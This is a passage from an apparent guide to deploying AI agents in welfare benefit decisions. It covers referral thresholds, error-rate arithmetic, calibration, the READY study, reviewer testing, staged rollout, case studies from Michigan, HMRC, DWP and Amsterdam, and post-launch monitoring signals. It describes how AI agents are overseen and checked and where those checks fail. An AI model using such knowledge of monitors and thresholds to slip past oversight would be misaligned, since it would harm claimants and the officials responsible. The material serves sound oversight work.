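A rule based on case type is the easiest to write and check. The office might refer every file with foreign documents and every request to waive a debt to a person. For some types of decision, the law requires a person to decide, whatever the test showed. The office could also let the agent approve people alone but refer every refusal. That protects eligible people, but then nobody checks the approvals.

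A rule based on the amount at stake has to take the chance of error into account. A staff check is worth its cost when

$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{share of errors staff correct} \times \text{loss from the error} > \text{cost of the check}$$

Suppose, as before, that a check costs $40 and catches half of the errors, and that a wrongful refusal costs a household $4,440. If a refusal has a 1% chance of being wrong, checking it saves $22 on average, which is less than the check costs. The savings exceed the cost once the chance of error is above 1.8%, or at a lower threshold if the office gives extra weight to hardship. A rule that refers debts above $5,000 should use the person's total debt, or someone with two debts of $3,000 will not be referred.

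Under a rule based on confidence, the agent states how sure it is of each decision, and the office refers cases below a threshold. This can catch difficult cases that no list of case types would include, but only if the agent is usually less confident when it is wrong.

### The error rate of the whole system

If $s$ is the autonomous share, $e_A$ the agent's error rate on the cases it settles and $e_R$ the reviewers' error rate on the cases it refers, then

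$$\text{system error} = s\,e_A + (1-s)\,e_R$$

Suppose the agent settles 70% of eligible people's renewals and wrongly refuses 1% of them, while reviewers wrongly refuse 6% of the people it refers:

| Eligible people | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the agent | 56,000 | 560 | 1% |
| Referred to staff | 24,000 | 1,440 | 6% |
| All | 80,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |

When the agent settles 70% of cases with a 1% error rate and reviewers decide the other 30% with a 6% error rate, the overall error rate is 2.5%. This is better than the 3% that staff achieved alone, but it misses the office's 2% limit, even though the agent's own rate is half that limit. Reviewers make 72% of the errors. The agent keeps the easy files and sends them the hard ones, so their higher rate doesn't mean they have become careless. Even if the agent made no errors, the overall rate would fall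 only to 1.8%.

The office needs the same calculation for wrongful approvals. Referring a case to a reviewer reduces either kind of error only if the reviewer is less likely than the agent to get that case wrong.

### How far to trust stated confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 95% confidence in 1,000 decisions and 880 are correct, it is overconfident, and the office should read its "95%" as 88%. Calibration matters whenever a rule uses the probability itself, as the cost calculation above does.

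An agent's confidence is useful for choosing which files to refer only if its wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An agent that states 90% confidence on every file and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which files to refer because it is the same for all of them.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how well 16 AI systems' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Each system answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. On the half of the cases used for development, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one ranged from 56% to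 71% across systems. A coin toss would give 50%. More accurate systems were not noticeably better at this. Some systems also used very few confidence values. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate those cases from each other.

The agent's stated confidence is a fairly weak signal of whether its decision is correct. An office should compare it with other signals, such as whether repeated runs on the same file produce different decisions, and use whichever best identifies wrong decisions in its own cases.

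### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An office that tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results will probably choose one that did well partly by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The office lists a few thresholds before the test, strictest first, and calculates the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate at each one. It moves down the list until a bound exceeds the limit, then uses the last threshold that passed.

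Suppose the office has 2,000 test cases from eligible people and will accept a wrongful refusal rate of at most 2% among those the agent settles:

| Refer below | Settled by the agent | Wrongly refused | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 1,100 | 9 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1,400 | 14 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 25 | 1.6% | 2.2% |

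The office chooses 90%. At 80% the observed error rate is still below 2%, but its upper bound isn't. The method can choose a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% would let the agent settle 200 more cases, 11 of them wrongly (5.5%). If reviewers get about 6% of such cases wrong, referring the cases to them would not reduce errors. The office should measure the reviewers' error rate on those particular cases before it pays for the reviews.

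The guarantee depends on the same conditions as the acceptance test's other error bounds, mainly that the test cases are independent and resemble the live ones. Conformal methods, which are widely used to limit a model's errors, usually make a similar assumption. If applicants learn which documents make the agent confident, the live cases will no longer resemble the test cases. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across settled cases, so all 14 errors could fall on one small group. It does not cover the referred cases.

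### The READY procedure

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, propose testing the agent and its reviewers as one system. Their procedure, called READY, has three steps:

1. Run the agent on a development set of cases, and find the cheapest referral rule with which agent and reviewers together meet a target.
2. Freeze the rule.
3. Apply it to cases that played no part in choosing it. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate meets the target.

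They split the 750 hospital cases into two sets of 375 and set a target of 76% correct. To allow for luck, they chose rules that got at least 81% right on the first set. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the rules chosen with such a margin met their target, compared with 46% of those chosen without one.

| System | Accuracy alone | Referred to reviewers | Success with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
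|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |

On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either but still failed because the lower bound on its success rate was well below 76%, even though the rate itself was just above 76%.

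The amount of review needed at a single target is a noisy way to compare systems, so an office should compare suppliers at several targets. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen had the more informative confidence scores, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. This happened because the nearest threshold Qwen could use went far beyond the target.

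No person reviewed any of these cases, so the results depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right. The last column of the table shows the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 would qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Using the same 90% for every system also favors those that refer only their hardest cases. An office can measure its reviewers' success rate instead of assuming it, and evidence from Michigan suggests that it should.

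### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million fixed-rule system, to detect fraud and impose penalties. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked. When an employer's wage report didn't match a worker's claim, MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the worker didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally deceived the agency. MiDAS, which had no means of assessing intent, recorded the same finding for certain answers, even when the worker stated that they had not meant to give false information.

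The agency then demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it could seize tax refunds and garnish wages. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits had ended. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but MiDAS treated her silence as proof of fraud, and the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Some people lost their homes to foreclosure, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

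Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that the state Auditor General found judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

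The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the U.S. Labor Department told her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations, according to a later opinion in the Cahoo case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. She disputed this, but in November the department formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations.

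The agency then reviewed its old findings. It overturned 93% of the first 22,427, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
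|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency thus reversed about 44,000 findings, about 34,000 of which the computer had made alone. The widely quoted 93%, which Ho and colleagues apply to nearly 40,000 people, is higher than the final figure for computer-only findings. According to the agency, in most cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing.

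Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. But 44% of these findings were still reversed, so involving a person was a poor safeguard. One reason is that staff could apply the same rules as MiDAS, which treated a missing reply as fraud. Another is that the agency averaged earnings over each quarter, a method similar to Robodebt's. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

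A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation and not to accept one. With a backlog to clear, they would have had a strong incentive to accept. An office should make it no harder to overrule the agent than to accept its proposal.

The agency also had trouble determining afterwards whether a person had decided a case. Its witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But according to the log, the findings were "batch", meaning automatic, and MiDAS completed the steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A referral system should record who reviewed a case, which documents they opened and how long they took.

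In a 2017 federal settlement, Michigan agreed to suspend collections and review the automated findings, and by August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In 2023 a federal appeals court cleared the agency's supervisors of liability because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A separate class action in the state courts, covering about 3,000 people, ended with a $20 million settlement that received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

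### How suggestions affect caseworkers

Even when their rules are sound, reviewers may accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias. An agent's written argument for refusing someone may be more persuasive than a risk score alone.

The best evidence on AI suggestions to benefits caseworkers looks encouraging at first. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients. Seeing a chatbot's answers improved accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. The chatbot's developer, Nava, took part in the evaluation.

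The benefit depends on the chatbot being right. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which varied the accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of delays in food aid, summarizes the finding that accurate chatbots can help caseworkers answer factual questions. A referral rule selects the cases the agent is most likely to get wrong, so the 40% average gain can't justify READY's assumption of 90% success on referred cases.

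Some agencies may not have the staff to review agents' decisions. Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, would let agents run without a person only under conditions that, Will reports, include minimal privileges for the agent, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks. These safeguards limit the damage an agent can do to computer systems, but they would not reveal that it had misread a payslip. A customs official at the same event argued for keeping humans in the loop.

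If nobody is available to review referred cases, the reviewers' term in the system-error formula is undefined, and the cases wait. The office then has to find more staff, give the agent only the case types it can handle alone, or do without the agent. Lowering the confidence threshold until the queue disappears would give the agent the cases it is worst at.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

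An office can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding test cases to their queue. Staff take closed files with settled answers, attach a wrong proposal of a kind the agent makes, and mix a few into each week's referrals. They block any resulting letters and payments. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are. Some test cases need correct proposals, because otherwise a reviewer who overruled everything would appear to catch every error.

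Suppose the agent wrongly proposes refusal for 15% of the eligible people it refers. In 200 test cases of this kind, reviewers catch the error in 132, or 66%. When the agent correctly proposes approval, they wrongly overrule it 1% of the time. Write $m$ for the share of wrong proposals, $c$ for the share of those that reviewers catch and $v$ for the share of correct proposals they overrule. Then

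$$e_R = m(1-c) + (1-m)v = 0.15 \times 0.34 + 0.85 \times 0.01 \approx 6\%$$

This is the 6% in the earlier example. Without reviewers, the agent would have wrongly refused 5.2% of all eligible people, so the reviewers more than halve the errors. To bring the whole system's error rate down to 2%, they would have to catch 77% of the wrong proposals. With only 200 test cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, so the office shouldn't plan on exactly 66%.

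The office can also test whether the agent's proposals mislead reviewers by hiding the proposal in a random half of the test cases until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If reviewers make fewer errors on that half, the office should hide the proposal in live cases too, even though each review may take longer.

Michigan's examiners could still have scored perfectly on such tests if the reference answers had also treated a missing reply as fraud.

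### How many reviewers the office needs

The invented office has ten caseworkers, each of whom decides 10,000 renewals a year. With 1,600 working hours each, they spend about ten minutes on a renewal. If the agent refers 30% of cases, reviewers receive 30,000 a year, or 577 a week:

| Time per referred case | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| 20 minutes | 10,000 | 6.3 |
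| 45 minutes | 22,500 | 14.1 |

The office should time reviewers on real referrals before it decides how many staff to keep. Ten minutes was the average for all files, but the agent now handles the easy ones, so a business case that assumes ten minutes per referral probably underestimates the review time. The office could cut its staff by more than two thirds if each referral took ten minutes, but it would need more staff than it had before introducing the agent if each took 45 minutes, which is how long it takes to write a reference answer.

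Reviewers may work faster if the agent points to a specific problem, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated staff checks of American food-aid cases before payment. In the typical state where both methods worked, choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags for specific discrepancies. Much of that advantage comes from assuming that reviewers take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged, but take ten minutes to check each part of an unflagged case and succeed only half the time. The combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors as reliably in practice. Flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never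 mentioned, and a reviewer who checks only the flag may miss other errors in the file.

The team also needs spare capacity. At 20 minutes a case, six reviewers can handle 554 cases a week, 23 fewer than are referred, so the backlog would reach about 1,200 after a year. Seven reviewers can handle 646 a week. If referrals rose by 20% for four weeks, perhaps because of a new form, a team of seven would fall about 185 cases behind and need nearly three weeks to catch up. Eight reviewers could keep up with the increase.

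No office can afford enough reviewers for every surge. Ho and colleagues report that during the pandemic, claims at American state unemployment agencies rose to as much as 33 times the normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. The office therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to a referred case that nobody can review in time. For renewals, it could keep paying the existing benefit until a reviewer is free. Some ineligible people would be paid for longer, but nobody would lose a benefit just because the queue was too long.

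## Moving from a pilot to full use

Suppose the supplier has improved the invented office's agent, reviewers now catch more of its wrong proposals, and the agent and reviewers together have passed a new acceptance test. At full use, the agent would settle 70% of renewals, or about 1,350 a week. Handing them all over at once would still be reckless, because the test used closed files, while in live work claimants phone, misread letters and send the wrong document. The office therefore gives the agent authority in stages.

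### Stages with entry and exit conditions

During shadow running, the agent and a caseworker each decide the same live renewals. The caseworker doesn't see the agent's answers, and only the caseworker's decisions take effect. Reviewers then determine reference answers for a random sample of the renewals, because a disagreement doesn't show whether the agent or the caseworker was wrong.

Shadow running can't hurt claimants, but it leaves some things untested. The agent can't write to anyone for a payslip, so the office doesn't learn whether people understand its letters or how many of them will phone. For that it needs a capped start, in which the agent's decisions count but only for a small, fixed number of cases a week. The office might plan these stages:

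| Stage | Renewals the agent settles each week | Start when | Finish when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | The agent and reviewers have passed the acceptance test | Reviewers have checked live files from 1,000 eligible people, and the agent would have wrongly refused at most 12 |
| Capped start | 100 | Staff can recheck every decision and have rehearsed taking over | Eight weeks have passed without an error that has a zero limit, and the agent's letters prompt no more calls than staff's letters do |
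| First increase | 400 | The responsible official has signed off the capped start | Eight weeks of rechecked samples are within the limits, and the referral queue isn't growing |
| Full use | About 1,350 | The official has signed off the first increase | The agent stays under continuing audit |

The cap limits the damage from an unforeseen fault. The office decided earlier that no single fault may affect more than 300 people. At 100 renewals a week, about 80 come from eligible people, so even a fault that refused all of them would take nearly four weeks to affect 300. At full volume, the same fault would take less than two working days.

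The office should choose the 100 at random from the renewals the agent would decide at full volume. If managers pick simple ones, the office will learn little about how the agent would handle the rest. Caseworkers continue to decide the others, so the office can compare their decisions with the agent's over the same weeks.

A stage also has to last long enough for its results to arrive. If claimants have a month to answer a letter, two weeks without complaints are almost no evidence that the stage is going well.

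### The UK's child benefit checks

Changing any part of the process used in a pilot, including the data, the checks, the staff and the letters, can change the result. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), changed several of these at once and suspended child benefit for thousands of eligible families. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated this in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The scheme matched one set of records against another and did not involve a language model. HMRC staff decided whether to suspend or end payments.

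Child benefit generally goes only to people who live in the UK, and some claimants move abroad without telling HMRC. In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and sent back the details of 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

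HMRC knew that these matches were unreliable, since the airline records include people who booked a flight and never took it. Experienced compliance staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

The first full rollout, from August 2025, turned out differently:

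| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Not yet settled in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC's figure for the pilot was 61%, which is the 2,245 ineligible people as a share of the 3,656 enquiries it opened. The 54% figure is the same people as a share of the 4,183 matches HMRC investigated, which include the 527 people whom the payroll check removed. (The check's 12% is a share of the original 4,262 matches, before HMRC dropped 79 for other reasons, such as the claimant's death.) Leaving out the payroll removals in both columns gives 61% for the pilot and 49% for the rollout, so the share of ineligible people fell on either measure.

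HMRC had planned to run the rollout with experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, and HMRC thought it was too complicated for these staff to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry. It also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, from 14 questions to 73, without testing the new version.

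The period covered by the Home Office's matches also changed by accident, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to the previous five years in the rollout. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period could include someone who had spent three months abroad in 2021 and returned long ago. Some claims were for children born after the claimant's trip.

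Before the rollout, HMRC could have estimated the effect of moving the payroll check. In the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 people with suspended payments were eligible, a false-flag share of 39%. Without the check, HMRC would also have suspended payments to the 527 people it cleared, and the share would have been 46%. In the rollout, the share was 59%, if everyone whom the later payroll check cleared was eligible. Moving the check therefore accounts for roughly a third of the increase between the pilot and the rollout.

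HMRC says the share of ineligible people was lower mainly because, after problems emerged, it let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. It adds that the later payroll check was less strict than the pilot's and worked in claimants' favour. The National Audit Office thinks the phone calls probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some people counted as eligible were not, and the 38% figure is too low. The five-year period probably contributed too, but the published figures don't separate the causes.

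Gaps in the data made some of the wrong matches predictable. The records covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland had the same problem if they came home across the land border with Ireland. The pilot also used only flight data, but it was small enough that few people noticed the problem.

### Growing faster than the results arrived

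HMRC began slowly. It opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week for seven weeks, then 1,438 in the week of 15 September and steadily more after that. Judging by the weekly figures, it had closed only about 400 of its first 2,000 enquiries by mid-September. Claimants had a month to reply, but HMRC opened another 14,750 enquiries in the four weeks after that first large batch.

Calls from claimants rose from early October, and around the middle of the month HMRC recognised that it had to act. The following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, reintroduced a simpler payroll check, apologised and began to restore payments. If it had waited for most of the first 2,000 enquiries to finish before opening more, it would probably have seen the problem when it was a tenth of the size.

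An internal audit that December found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme and no committee for approving the move from pilot to rollout. At a workshop in May, staff had agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff had felt empowered to make these decisions. Nobody formally assessed the risks or asked HMRC's customer specialists about the letters.

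A cross-government board had to approve the wider data sharing, and it did so based on the pilot's results. HMRC had already decided not to keep the process used in the pilot, but it did not tell the board about the planned changes before final approval in July. HMRC considered these internal matters outside the board's remit, though the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes.

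HMRC's performance measures also lacked a target for how claimants fared. They covered ineligible claims and losses prevented, and HMRC could not later calculate how long eligible families had waited for their money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. A National Audit Office press summary refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants with suspended payments. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the later payroll check cleared.

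HMRC estimates that the rollout still saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The auditors urged HMRC to keep trying new methods but to control the risks better.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the forms. HMRC again checked payroll records first, the travel data now included ferries and trains, and claimants had a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything. This was effectively a pilot of a new process. HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week in late April. At that pace, 23,794 enquiries would take more than four years, so HMRC will want to expand faster. A new internal group will base increases on performance, but the audit report mentions no numerical condition for them. HMRC would be wise to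 write one down before it comes under pressure to expand again.

### Housing benefit reviews that found half as many errors

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar disappointment with a statistical risk model for housing benefit, which scored each award by the chance that the claimant's circumstances had changed. In 2019, 16 councils tried it by fully reviewing high-risk and medium-risk cases. The department's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, reports that 64% of the high-risk reviews changed the award, compared with 22% of the medium-risk ones. The department then paid for reviews of the 400,000 highest-scoring cases a year.

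In live use, only 37% of the reviews prompted by the DWP's algorithm found a wrong award in 2020–21, then 34% and 37% in the next two years, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people were reviewed even though their award was correct.

The cause is unclear, but the live scheme differed from the pilot in several ways. The department replaced its risk data in early 2020. The pandemic then delayed the scheme and ruled out some kinds of review. When the scheme resumed, 266 councils took part, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *LA Welfare Direct 1/2021* (2021). Councils chose how to review cases. The scores did not account for recent reviews, so a case that a council had just checked could appear on its list again.

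The longer list may have been enough by itself. If 36% of the live reviews were of cases like the pilot's high-risk group and the other 64% were like its medium-risk group, the expected result would be

$$0.36 \times 64\% + 0.64 \times 22\% \approx 37\%$$

Nothing published shows that this was the actual mix. But an office should expect a smaller share of its flags to be correct as it works further down a ranked list.

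Two other explanations don't account for the fall. Reviews leave fewer errors for later reviews to find, but the share had already fallen to 37% in the first year. Councils also didn't count successes more strictly. Under the Department for Work and Pensions' *Appendix A*, a list of questions and answers for councils, a council could record a successful review if a claimant didn't respond and it ended the claim, which would tend to raise the live figure.

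A fall this large is easy to detect. If the true share were still 64%, a random sample of 100 reviews would almost never show 37%, so a capped start with a written exit condition would have exposed the problem within weeks. The department might have carried on anyway, since each pound spent on reviews in 2021–22 saved £2.71. But the scheme bothered many more households than the pilot had suggested, and an exit condition that covers only savings would miss that.

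### Amsterdam stops its welfare fraud model

Amsterdam set fairness conditions before its pilot and gave up when it couldn't be sure of meeting them. Its statistical model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did.

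According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with data from the city, the city chose to measure fairness by whether the same share of all applicants in each group faced a needless investigation. The city preferred this measure because investigations are a burden in themselves. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit someone's home.

The choice mattered, because the first version of the model looked unfair to different groups on different measures:

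| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't equalise all such error measures across them.

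The city began with a form of shadow running, applying the model to a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. After the city changed the weight of different groups in the training data, the model's gap between nationalities almost disappeared.

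The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

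The training data probably explains some of the extra flags. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 male applicants. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 of 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time.

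The city's own account is more favourable. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each one in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up the only comparison that could have settled whether the model performed better.

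In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that it was preventing unintended discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database, lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's earlier statement that the model could outperform staff in selecting applications to investigate.

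Stopping was consistent with the condition the city had set, and few governments in this field have been as strict with themselves. But no pilot can provide certainty. With a condition such as "the wrongful flag rate in each group is below 5%, with 95% confidence", the city could have calculated how many applications the pilot needed, and the model would have had a chance to pass. The city also never required caseworkers to meet the same condition. They went back to reviewing applications when the pilot ended, although the city's analysis had found their flags biased against women and Dutch nationals.

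### Changes that require requalification

The working rule is that an acceptance test or pilot covers only the process the office tested, and a changed process needs requalification. The office should decide beforehand which changes count and how much of the testing to repeat:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier installs a new version or alters its settings | The acceptance test and shadow running |
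| Instructions or rules | The savings limit rises | The legal check, the regression tests and new cases near the limit |
| Data | Records cover five years instead of one | A test on a random sample of the new data |
| Checks and tools | A payroll check moves to the end, or the agent gains access to payments | The test of the agent and reviewers together |
| Referral rule | The confidence threshold falls | The same test at the new threshold, with fresh cases |
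| People | Temporary staff replace experienced reviewers, or each has half the time | The hidden test cases that measure reviewers |
| Letters and deadlines | A form grows from 14 questions to 73 | A capped start with real claimants |
| Type of case | The agent takes on another region or benefit | The acceptance test, on cases of the new type |

An increase in volume requires a new test only if it skips a planned step. Reviewers and phone lines that can handle 400 decisions a week may not be able to handle 1,350.

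People don't always notice when a process changes, so before each stage somebody outside the project team should compare the live process with the tested one, item by item. They should check the data itself as well as the totals. HMRC's overall match rate didn't show the five-year period, but a simple count of absences by year would have. For an agent, the contract should forbid the supplier from changing the model without notice, since a new version can arrive without anyone at the office changing a setting.

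Suppliers release new models every few months, and if a full test of each one is too expensive, claimants could be left with an older, less accurate agent. Comparing the old and new versions on the same files makes retesting much cheaper. When both versions give the same yes-or-no answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so reviewers need to check only the files where they differ. Suppose the office runs both versions on files from 1,000 eligible people and they differ on 30. Reviewers check those 30 and find that the old version was right on 20 and the new one on 10. The new version therefore makes ten more wrongful refusals, an increase of one percentage point. The office can reject a worse version this way before paying for a full test, but it still needs the full test to show that a new version is within the limits.

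Urgent corrections can't always wait for a test either. In October 2025, HMRC used phone confirmations without testing them first, which let eligible families get their money back sooner, although it made the results harder to interpret. The office can therefore allow immediate changes that restore payments or return cases to staff. It should record these changes and give the agent back its authority over those cases only after the agent passes the test again.

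## Monitoring after launch and stopping the system

The invented office's improved agent is in full use. Together with its reviewers, it wrongly refuses 1% of eligible people. If that rate rises, the office won't see the increase directly, because a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal until someone rechecks the file. The office has to watch for indirect signs, decide beforehand which of them will lead it to stop the agent, and be able to repair the damage.

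### Five signals and their faults

| Signal | How soon it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Weeks | Small samples miss small changes |
| Appeals and complaints | Days to months | Many people never complain |
| Referral rate | The same day | A change may mean harder files or a worse agent |
| Approval rates by group | Days | Applicants' circumstances also affect them |
| Automated checks of the agent's records | Minutes | They find only faults that somebody foresaw |

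In a random audit, auditors decide a sample of recent cases again without seeing the original decisions, as they did when measuring the staff error rate. Of the five signals, only this one gives an unbiased error rate. The sample should include cases referred to staff, and auditors should record who made each original decision, because suspending the agent won't help if staff are making the mistakes.

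Appeals come mostly from people who know the rules and can write a letter, and their number depends heavily on how willing people are to appeal, as well as on the error rate. Suppose, as before, that 10% of wrongly refused people and 2% of rightly refused people appeal. With a 1% wrongful refusal rate, the office receives 448 appeals a year. If the rate triples to 3%, appeals rise by only 36%, to 608. If the rate stays at 1% but a free AI tool makes everyone twice as likely to appeal, appeals double. When an appeal succeeds, the office should look for other refusals with the same cause.

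The referral rate is easy to measure. The agent normally refers 30% of renewals, or about 577 a week, and chance alone would rarely move the rate below 27% or above 33%. A fall to 25% could mean that the files have become easier or that the agent has become overconfident, so someone has to read a few of the files.

Approval rates are best for finding sudden faults. In the earlier changed-payslip example, which left 154 eligible people a week without their benefit, the office's approval rate would fall from 81% to about 73% in the first week, far more than chance would explain. A breakdown by employer would show where to look, and the office could stop the fault before it reached the cap of 300 people. A gradual rise in errors is harder to recognise, because a fall of one or two points could also mean that fewer applicants are eligible.

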